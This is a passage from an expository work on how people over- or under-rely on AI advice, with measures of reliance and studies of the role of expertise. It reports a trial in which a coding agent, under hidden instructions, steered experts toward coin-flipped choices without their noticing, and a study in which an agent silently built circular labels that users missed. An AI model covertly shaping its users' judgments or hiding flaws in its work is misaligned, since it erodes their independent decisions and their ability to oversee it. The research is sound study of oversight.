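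Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to read. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a one-sentence note pointing out unusual apartments. The note helped more than seeing the full model did, and with it the difference between the visible formula and the black box almost disappeared.

Besides showing its formula, a tool can be transparent by explaining each recommendation, and several early studies found that people made better decisions when it did. But in those studies the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more would have improved their results. Suppose a tool is right 90 times in 100, and an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept whatever it recommends. Over 100 cases, they accept nine more correct recommendations and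 one more wrong one. Their decisions improve on average, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Across three datasets, people and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

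Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that the earlier explanations had been too much work to check. An explanation saves no time if reading it takes as long as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

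Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes got harder. Highlighting the suggested route made no difference to overreliance in the easy and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the hardest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because checking whether a coloured line hit a wall was much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to check because people had to trace them onto the maze. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as the formula predicts when *L* rises. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a choice that depends on the effort and rewards involved, rather than an unavoidable defect of human thinking.

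Explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, though, because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. If lending software cites a short employment history as the reason for a refusal, the loan officer can confirm that the history is short and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

Most of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review are less favourable. They conclude that explanations can make people more comfortable with a system but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. The 35 studies do not include the apartment experiments or the work by Bansal and colleagues, so they are mostly separate evidence. The total of 19,774 participants is less impressive than it sounds, because 9,000 of them took part in a single study of aeroplane identification and only three of the studies concern finance.

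Individual studies suggest why explanations fail. Among 92 radiologists who read mammograms, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. But more detail doesn't reliably help. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations were harder to process in personnel selection, and in a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, several kinds of explanation did not significantly improve people's ability to detect wrong advice.

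These studies suggest that an explanation reduces overreliance when it exposes the error and when checking it takes much less work than doing the task unaided. It tends to increase overreliance when people treat it as a sign of competence or when it directs their attention to whatever supports the recommendation. A long or technical explanation can also increase overreliance by leaving people less attention for the case. The apartment experiments used a simple formula and the maze studies a simulated AI, so neither shows how people respond to a fluent written justification from a current language model. Romeo and Conti cite work suggesting that people find longer explanations more plausible, which could make overreliance worse.

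Whether a check is worthwhile for the loan officer therefore depends largely on the kind of mistake the software has made. The applicant with the missing credit limit, for example, appears to be using 90% of her available credit. If the screen shows that reason and her file contains a statement with the actual limit, the officer can find the error in a minute. The explanation has raised *d* and lowered *c*. At a tenth of the loss, the check is still worth only €5 to the officer, but it may now cost less than that.

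The gig worker is harder to help. The software could truthfully explain that it marked him down for irregular income. The officer would see irregular income in his file and probably feel more confident in the refusal. The explanation would not show her that the training data contained too few people like him. She needs information about the tool's record with such applicants, or enough knowledge of lending to doubt the reason it gives. There is some evidence that knowledge helps. In a loan-assessment experiment with 40 students that Romeo and Conti review, Dikmen and Burns gave some of the students facts about lending alongside the AI's predictions, and those students relied less on the wrong ones.

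## Measuring how much a decision rests on automated advice

A bank that wants to know how much its loan officers rely on their software can start by counting. Its log records what the tool recommended and what the officer decided, which is enough for two measures:

agreement rate = decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions

override rate = decisions that depart from the recommendation ÷ all decisions

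The officer who followed the tool in 4,900 of 5,000 applications has an agreement rate of 98% and an override rate of 2%. The two rates always add up to 100%, so a bank that knows one can calculate the other.

### Two officers who agree equally often

Suppose two officers each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the tool is wrong in 100 of them.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 900 | 890 | 840 |
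| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 94% |
| Errors | 60 | 160 |

Officers A and B each override the tool 60 times. The tool alone would have made 100 errors. A rejects 50 of its wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones, which reduces the total to 60 errors. B rejects 60 correct recommendations and accepts all 100 wrong ones, which raises it to 160.

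The wrong-advice acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, distinguishes A from B. It is 50% for A and 100% for B. An officer who rejected everything the tool recommended would score a perfect 0%, so the rate should be read together with the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. That share is about 1% for A and 7% for B.

A high override rate can also mislead, because a supervisor might take it for healthy scepticism. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, and in 20.8% of all trials they were rejecting correct advice. They rejected 28% of the correct recommendations and 39% of the wrong ones, so they accepted 61% of the wrong advice. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often they followed the AI but did not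 make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Recording a judgement first

Even officer B may not have relied on the tool. If she would have made 80 of those 100 mistakes by herself, the tool misled her in only 20 cases. To find out, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the advice and let them revise. This design comes from the judge-advisor framework, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a way of studying human advice that researchers later applied to AI. For yes-or-no decisions it gives the switch fraction:

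switch fraction = cases where the person changes her answer to match the tool ÷ cases where they first disagreed

An officer who initially disagrees with the tool in 100 of 1,000 cases and switches to its answer in 40 of them has an agreement rate of 94% and a switch fraction of 40%. Another officer who initially disagrees in 300 of 1,000 cases and switches in 240 also has an agreement rate of 94%, but her switch fraction is 80%, and the tool changed six times as many of her decisions. The two measures also differed widely in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers. On one task, when the advisers all agreed, participants' final answers matched theirs 91% of the time, but participants switched in only 56% of the cases where they had first disagreed.

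Changing an answer after seeing a tool's advice can make it better or worse. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, but about half of the experiments used a pair of measures to separate good changes from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong initial answer when the tool is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right initial answer when the tool is wrong.

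*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculates similar figures from 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own answer, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so keeping their own answers this often caused more errors than it prevented.

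Berger and colleagues borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The first, *d*′, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The second, *c*, is the general tendency to reject advice, whatever its quality. If *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, the average figures give:

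*d*′ = *z*(0.34) − *z*(0.20) ≈ 0.43

*c* = −½ × (*z*(0.34) + *z*(0.20)) ≈ 0.63

A *d*′ of zero would mean that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, so 0.43 means that they had a weak ability to tell the two apart. A positive *c* means that they leaned towards rejecting advice.

But asking people for a first answer may itself change how they treat the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, in which some participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's prediction and others saw the prediction from the start. Those who answered first came closer to the ideal level of reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Most of this research therefore covers non-experts who answered before seeing the advice, whereas a loan officer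 usually sees the score when she opens the file.

A control group can partly replace the first answer. Suppose that in cases where the tool is right, officers without it decide correctly 70% of the time and officers with it 85% of the time. In every 100 such cases, the tool could have corrected 30 wrong decisions and corrected 15, so officers followed correct advice about half the time when they would otherwise have been wrong. This estimate assumes, as Berger and colleagues do in their model, that nobody abandons an answer that matches the tool's advice.

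### When the advice is a number

A credit limit can move part of the way towards the tool's figure, which a switch fraction can't register. The usual measure for amounts is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

An officer who would have set a limit of €10,000 sees a recommendation of €6,000 and settles on €7,000. She has moved €3,000 of the €4,000 towards the tool's figure, so the weight of advice is (7,000 − 10,000) ÷ (6,000 − 10,000) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the recommendation, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she had raised the limit above €10,000, the weight would be negative.

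Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate she and the tool are. Officers with very different habits can also have the same average weight. An officer who always chooses the midpoint between their own figure and the tool's has an average weight of 0.5, and so does one who adopts half of the tool's figures without question and ignores the rest.

The formula can give misleading results when the advice is close to the person's first figure. If the tool had recommended €9,900 and the officer had settled on €9,500, the weight would be 5, although her first figure was close to the tool's. If the tool's figure had matched her first figure exactly, the weight could not be calculated. Researchers therefore have to clean the data. For its forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and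 cut off all weights below 0 or above 1. After this cleaning, participants gave a personal AI a weight of 0.41 and a human expert 0.44. A pooled estimate from the same experiment put the personal AI at 0.55, with a wide margin of error. A bank comparing two branches would need to calculate the weight the same way for both.

### Four studies of clinicians

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with influence in four medical studies. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the participants it describes add up to 314. The clinicians looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, abnormal heartbeats on ECGs, spinal fractures on X-rays, and bleeding or inflammation in endoscopy videos. They always gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Most of the AI systems were simulations with a set accuracy.

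Campagner and colleagues also calculated an influence index. They took the agreement between the clinicians' final diagnoses and the AI's, corrected for chance agreement, and subtracted the same figure for the clinicians' first diagnoses. An index of zero means seeing the advice brought the clinicians' diagnoses no closer to the AI's.

| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Changes to match the AI, as a share of all cases | Influence index |
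|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| X-ray | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| MRI | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement rate, but the AI's advice had the most influence in the X-ray study and the least in the MRI study. The radiologists who read the MRI scans mostly agreed with the AI because they had reached the same diagnosis before seeing its advice. When their own diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was correct, they kept their own far more often than they switched. A hospital that measured reliance by agreement would have concluded that the two groups relied on the AI about equally.

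Studies of reliance can use different denominators, which have to be checked before comparing results. In the third column, Campagner and colleagues divide by all cases, whereas a switch fraction divides only by initial disagreements. Their figures convert to switch fractions of roughly 45% for the X-rays and 10% for the MRI scans.

The contrast is clear, but the X-ray figure is uncertain because it comes from seven orthopaedists who each read twelve images. In the endoscopy study, which had 274 participants, people also seldom changed their minds. None of the four studies involved a patient whose treatment depended on the answer.

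### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

For yes-or-no decisions, Guo and colleagues compare a person's switch fraction with an ideal Bayesian's. Their method also shows how much a person loses by following the tool too often and how much by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose an officer disagrees with the tool about 100 applications, 50 from salaried applicants and 50 from gig workers. The tool is right in 45 of the salaried cases but only 10 of the gig-worker cases. Since these are yes-or-no decisions, the officer is right whenever the tool is wrong.

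- If she always sided with the tool, she would get 55 decisions right, and if she always kept her own view, 45. Guo and colleagues call the better of the two the baseline.
- The best she could do is to follow the tool on salaried applicants and herself on gig workers, which gives 45 + 40 = 85 right decisions. This is the benchmark, and it is 30 above the baseline.
- In fact she sides with the tool 55 times. With that number of concessions, the best result would come from giving way on all 50 salaried applicants and 5 gig workers, for an average of 82 right decisions. Siding with the tool five times too often therefore costs her 3. This is the reliance loss.
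- She actually gives way on 40 salaried applicants and 15 gig workers, and gets about 68 right. The other 14 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following the tool in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the possible gain of 30, which makes the reliance loss 10% and the discrimination loss 47%. A warning to "trust the software less" would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

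Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the law-school admission test questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations failed to help because people overrelied on the AI. Participants followed the AI more often than the benchmark did, but nearly all of their performance loss came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often.

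The baseline can also show that a human check can add little. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Even an ideal decision-maker who combined the two would barely have beaten the AI. If a bank's officers could add as little to their tool's advice, asking why they were checking it would matter more than measuring how well they used it.

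The method treats every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the tool's, so it doesn't fit a credit limit set between the two. It also needs enough similar cases to estimate whether the person or the tool is likely to be right in each, and real loan files are rarely that similar.

### Changing the advice at random

Randomising the advice across many similar applications shows how much it affects officers' decisions as a group. The effect can't be observed directly in a single case, because an officer can't decide the same application twice with different advice and no memory of the first decision. If a coin flip determines whether officers see "approve" or "refuse" on each application, only the advice differs between the two groups. Suppose officers approve 70% of the applications marked "approve" and 30% of those marked "refuse". The outcome then depends on the advice for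 at least 40 in every 100 applicants.

A bank could not ethically do this, because it would have to put false warnings on real people's applications. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found a way to run such an experiment in admissions at a selective American university. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about an individual applicant. If chance determines which model's score the admissions reader sees, some applicants get a better score than the other model would have given them, but nobody gets a score from a model known to be worse.

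The university had stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, just as applications were rising, and it wanted a score to help staff decide where to focus. The researchers trained two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission and converted the predictions into scores from 1 to 10. Both models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The average scores were almost identical, but the models gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

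In the 2022 admissions round, each of 19,545 applications showed the score from one model, picked at random. Admissions officers read the whole application and did not know which model had produced the score. No applicant was admitted or rejected automatically based on a score.

Lee and colleagues measured what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

algorithmic sensitivity = chance of admission with the higher score shown − chance of admission with the lower score shown

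They calculated it for the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. Applicants did worse when they were shown a score from one model that was three points higher than the other's, but better when they were shown a score from the second model that was four points higher than the first's.

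Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an extra point would have raised their chances by a quarter. A check on the 3,561 applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model is more persuasive. Those applicants had much better odds of admission, and the estimated effect was half a percentage point in the opposite direction to the one expected.

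The models were trained on the university's own past decisions, so their scores would have predicted the officers' choices even if no officer had looked at them. Someone using only ordinary records could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion, that the officers followed the scores, because applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often all the way up the scale.

The result has two possible explanations, and the experiment cannot separate them. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously while disregarding differences of a point or two. The experiment also compared one score with another and never with no score at all, so it can't show whether having scores changed how the officers worked. And a score that helps staff allocate their attention puts less pressure on them than a screen that says "refuse". The finding is good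 evidence that experienced professionals can resist arbitrary differences in a score, but a bank shouldn't assume that its loan officers do. (Anthropic, an AI company, has also used randomised advice, in a trial that the next section describes.)

Measuring algorithmic sensitivity doesn't require knowing the correct decision, so it suits college admissions, where the university has several aims in choosing a class. It would also suit the financial adviser with three equally sound investments. Her firm could randomize which one the software listed first. If the order made no difference, advisers would choose the first investment a third of the time. Choosing it 80% of the time would mean they were relying heavily on the software.

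### What an ordinary log can show

The measures differ in the information they need.

| Measure | Person's own judgement first | Known right answer | Randomised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and override rates | No | No | No |
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | No | Yes | No |
| Switch fraction, weight of advice, influence index | Yes | No | No |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Yes | Yes | No |
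| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic sensitivity | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary log directly provides only the agreement and override rates, and these are the least informative measures of reliance. The log can't provide a meaningful wrong-advice acceptance rate, even once the bank knows who repaid, because the result would be the same for careful and careless officers. The bank learns that an "approve" was wrong only when a borrower defaults, and only people who received a loan can default. The officer must therefore have accepted every "approve" known to be wrong, so her acceptance rate for wrong approvals is always 100%. A "refuse" can be proved wrong only if she overrode it and the borrower repaid, so her acceptance rate for wrong refusals is always 0%.

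To classify tools by reliance, a regulator would have to ask banks for data beyond the usual log. Some of it would be cheap to collect. The software could hide its score on a random 250 of an officer's 5,000 files until she had entered her own decision. If she disagreed with the tool on 25 of them, the bank could estimate her switch fraction to within about 20 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish an officer who nearly always switches to the tool's answer from one who rarely does, and pooling results from several officers would give a more precise estimate for the branch. This method would probably understate officers' usual reliance if deciding first makes people more likely to stick with their own decisions.

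Randomisation avoids that problem, because officers can work as they normally do. A bank that retrains its model every year may already have two versions of similar accuracy, and it could pick at random which one scores each application. It would need many applications to detect a small effect, as the university did with 14,305. But if officers were simply following the model's recommendations, the effect would be large, and a few hundred applications on which the two versions gave opposite recommendations would reveal it.

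## How expertise changes deference

A bank that tested its loan officers in these ways would probably find that some follow the software much more than others. Whether veterans follow it least, as most managers would expect, depends partly on what they are experts in, because three kinds of knowledge could help someone resist wrong advice.

Subject expertise is knowledge of the decision itself. An officer with twenty years in lending may recognise that a gig worker's irregular income is normal for his trade. Expertise in how AI systems fail applies across products. An officer who has it expects any model to do badly on people who were rare in its training data. Tool expertise is knowledge of one product, such as knowing that this bank's software substitutes the highest past balance when a credit limit is missing. A person can have one kind without the others. The veteran lending officer may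 never have heard of training data, and a computer scientist may not know whether a florist's winter losses are alarming.

Most studies measure only subject expertise, usually as years in the job, so there is much less evidence on the other two.

### Where experience helps

Some of the clearest evidence that experience protects people from automation bias comes from breast screening. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

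| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The groups did equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that audited only those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did about twice as well as the others, but it had only five radiologists, and they still got fewer than half of these mammograms right. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes each group would have made without one.

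In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in images unaided, then assessed the same images two weeks later with the AI's figures. They gave up 38 correct estimates for wrong AI ones, about 7% of the total. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%. These rates are shares of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the chance of giving in to harmful advice was higher than 7%.

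Specialists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working without it. Those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. Relying less was not necessarily better, because the AI improved the specialists' average performance. An experienced specialist who relied on it less may have avoided some bad advice but missed more good advice.

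In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of medical diagnosis, physicians with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with the advice they received. But physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from another person.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, suggests that experience might help because physicians use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to let it replace theirs. This only works if the physician has already formed a view. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgment also became more deferential, particularly when a language model had written an accompanying explanation.

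### A hidden flaw in a finished analysis

A radiologist can look at the image again, but someone using an AI agent to carry out a whole analysis may never look at the step where it makes a mistake. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company deal with such a mistake. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to use an AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, which participants could read in the written instructions.

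With no further guidance, the agent made up a substitute for the missing record from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which invalidates the predictions. Suppose a bank has no record of defaults, so an analyst counts everyone with three late payments as a defaulter, then trains a model to predict "default" from late payments. The model will match the analyst's labels almost every time but will have learned nothing about who actually defaults.

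Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Eleven of the models contained the flaw, and none of the eleven people who built them noticed. Ma and colleagues divided participants into experts and novices by how they rated their own data-science skills and experience. Of those who built a model, four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%) missed the flaw. If one more expert had missed it, the experts would have had the worse record, so these percentages are very weak evidence about whether expertise helps. The only two participants who recognised the problem were both data scientists, which may be more informative.

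Expertise had a clearer effect on how well people understood their own work. On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the job to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. That expert explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

How people worked seems to have mattered at least as much as what they knew. Participants who led more of the work tended to understand it better (a correlation of 0.73) but finish less of it (−0.59). Two designers with little data-science experience handed in complete analyses but could not answer any of the questions about them. Novices also tended to overestimate their own involvement. Before the session, seven of the twelve said they kept more control than they did in the session, and none said they kept less. The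 study had 20 participants from one company, who rated their own expertise, so these patterns need testing in larger studies.

Experts sometimes delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, found that the agent did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise in the subject. This needn't conflict with the smaller study, because an expert can specify a large job precisely, hand it over and still make the important decisions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do.

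### Pilots and heart sounds

The pilots in the 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers flew highly automated aircraft for a living. They still missed about half of the failures that the automation did not report, and almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though their other instruments showed normal readings. Despite years of training, they made the same two types of error as students using a joystick.

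Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether medical professionals notice when a good AI system starts to fail. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

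In the first block, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly, while copying the AI every time would have given them 90%. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and their accuracy fell to 58%. There were only two possible answers, so they accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly over the session.

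Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not protect participants either. In the last block, those who answered first gave correct final answers 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and that number rose to only 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

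In the trial, work experience and self-rated skill made no difference to the results. This is limited evidence that expertise has no effect, because almost half of the participants had no professional experience, few were cardiologists, and only one in six had worked with digital heart recordings before. Participants also made their diagnoses in an unfamiliar setting, a quiet room with no patient and no medical history. The trial mostly shows how people early in their medical careers respond to a failing tool.

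As the AI got worse, participants lost confidence in their own ears faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led them to question themselves instead of the machine. Some arithmetic shows why that could be reasonable, and why real skill ought to help. If *h* is the share of recordings a physician gets right alone and *a* is the AI's accuracy, then whenever the two disagree on a yes-or-no question:

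chance that the AI is right = *a* × (1 − *h*) ÷ [*a* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*) × *h*]

Suppose a physician and an AI tool make their mistakes independently, and the physician believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If she is right 75% of the time, she should conclude that the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements, and she should defer to it. If she is right 95% of the time, the figure is only 56%, so a second look at the evidence could easily change which of them is more likely to be right.

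The better physician would also notice the malfunction sooner. In ten recordings, she should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI about once. If its accuracy falls to 50%, she will disagree with it about five times, which is hard to overlook. The weaker physician already expects nearly three disagreements in ten, so an increase to five could look like chance.

### A coin flip behind the advice

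The errors in those studies were mistakes by any standard, but many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make these decisions themselves when they work with AI agents. The paper behind that article, *Who's Aligned to Whom* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention has caused.

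The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much a farm advice programme had achieved, then recommend that the cooperative extend the programme to all its farms or end it. First they had to make four decisions about the analysis, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out alongside the final recommendation:

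- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs;
- compare the farms' output levels after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much their output changed over time;
- assess all the member farms, or only those enrolled in the programme;
- count every farm equally, or in proportion to its production.

For each of the five choices, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that someone had set the agent's position in advance.

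On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it did not.

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

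Afterwards the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, in some cases almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The rest may still have been aware of its influence, since people explaining a statistical method normally give the reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. But a manager reading the explanations could not have known that a coin flip lay behind most of the choices.

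It isn't clear that the analysts did anything wrong. Both options were defensible, the agent's arguments were honest, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is usually a virtue. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and it would have argued equally well for that option if the coin had landed the other way. The analysts could have weighed every argument they heard fairly and still chosen an option because of a coin flip.

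The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favored it, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the agent had no influence, so the result was not significant by the standard the researchers had registered. The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, because the four earlier choices affected whether the estimated productivity gain reached the roughly 3% to 4% that the cooperative's board wanted. The agent's positions on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

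The hidden instructions are the trial's most serious limitation, because an ordinary agent isn't told to argue for one side. It may still favor certain options, since the agent chose the same five in 91% of runs when the researchers ran it without such instructions. An ordinary agent might therefore push analysts less hard than the one in the trial but push them all in the same direction, so that dozens who believed they had worked independently would make the same choices.

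The trial also covered only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

The agent also made the work much better. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses people did without AI and 6% of those they did with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A firm that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would get slower work with many more mistakes, but if it allowed the agent, the analysts would contribute much less of the judgment than readers would assume from their signatures.

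### Knowing how AI fails, and knowing the tool

Deference to AI doesn't fall steadily as people become more familiar with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the 9,000-person study in Romeo and Conti's review, Horowitz and Kahn asked adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them advice from a human or an AI, and let them change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

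A plausible reason is that people learn what AI can do before they learn how it fails. If so, a one-hour introduction to AI might make loan officers more deferential. The study can't confirm this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not follow anyone through a course. It also tested members of the public in an imaginary military scenario.

Knowing that an AI may mislead doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from its influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites research in which warning people about a biased AI made them no better at avoiding its effects. It describes a neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on her grant proposals and doesn't worry about its influence because her "mind is active". The analysts with the coding agent may have felt the same. But in the personnel experiment by Kupfer and colleagues,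 people checked more thoroughly after a warning that the AI could make mistakes. The two findings could both hold if a warning helps with facts that people can look up, such as a candidate's qualifications, but not with an argument that has already changed how they see the problem.

Hardly any of this research isolates knowledge of a particular tool. The closest is *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, which surveyed 61 cardiologists on how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action after an AI contradicted it. On average, they required 69% confidence if they had found coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65% if only the AI had found it. Their answers were not significantly related to years of experience, the number of heart scans they reviewed each month, or current use of AI. Current use is a poor substitute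 for tool expertise, though, because the questions were about AI tools in general. The cardiologists were also predicting their own behaviour, which the novices with the data-science agent did badly.

The heart-sound trial shows how knowledge of a tool can mislead users once the tool changes. Participants knew how accurate the AI had been in testing, and they had used it on up to 30 recordings before it began to fail completely. The accuracy figure no longer applied by then, and it probably made the failure harder to recognise. A loan officer who learned her software's weaknesses three years ago may be in a similar position if the bank has retrained the model twice since.

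### Experts who listen too little

Experts also make the error of deferring too little. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave an AI's predictions too little weight. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants would have done better if they had copied the AI instead of adding their own judgment.

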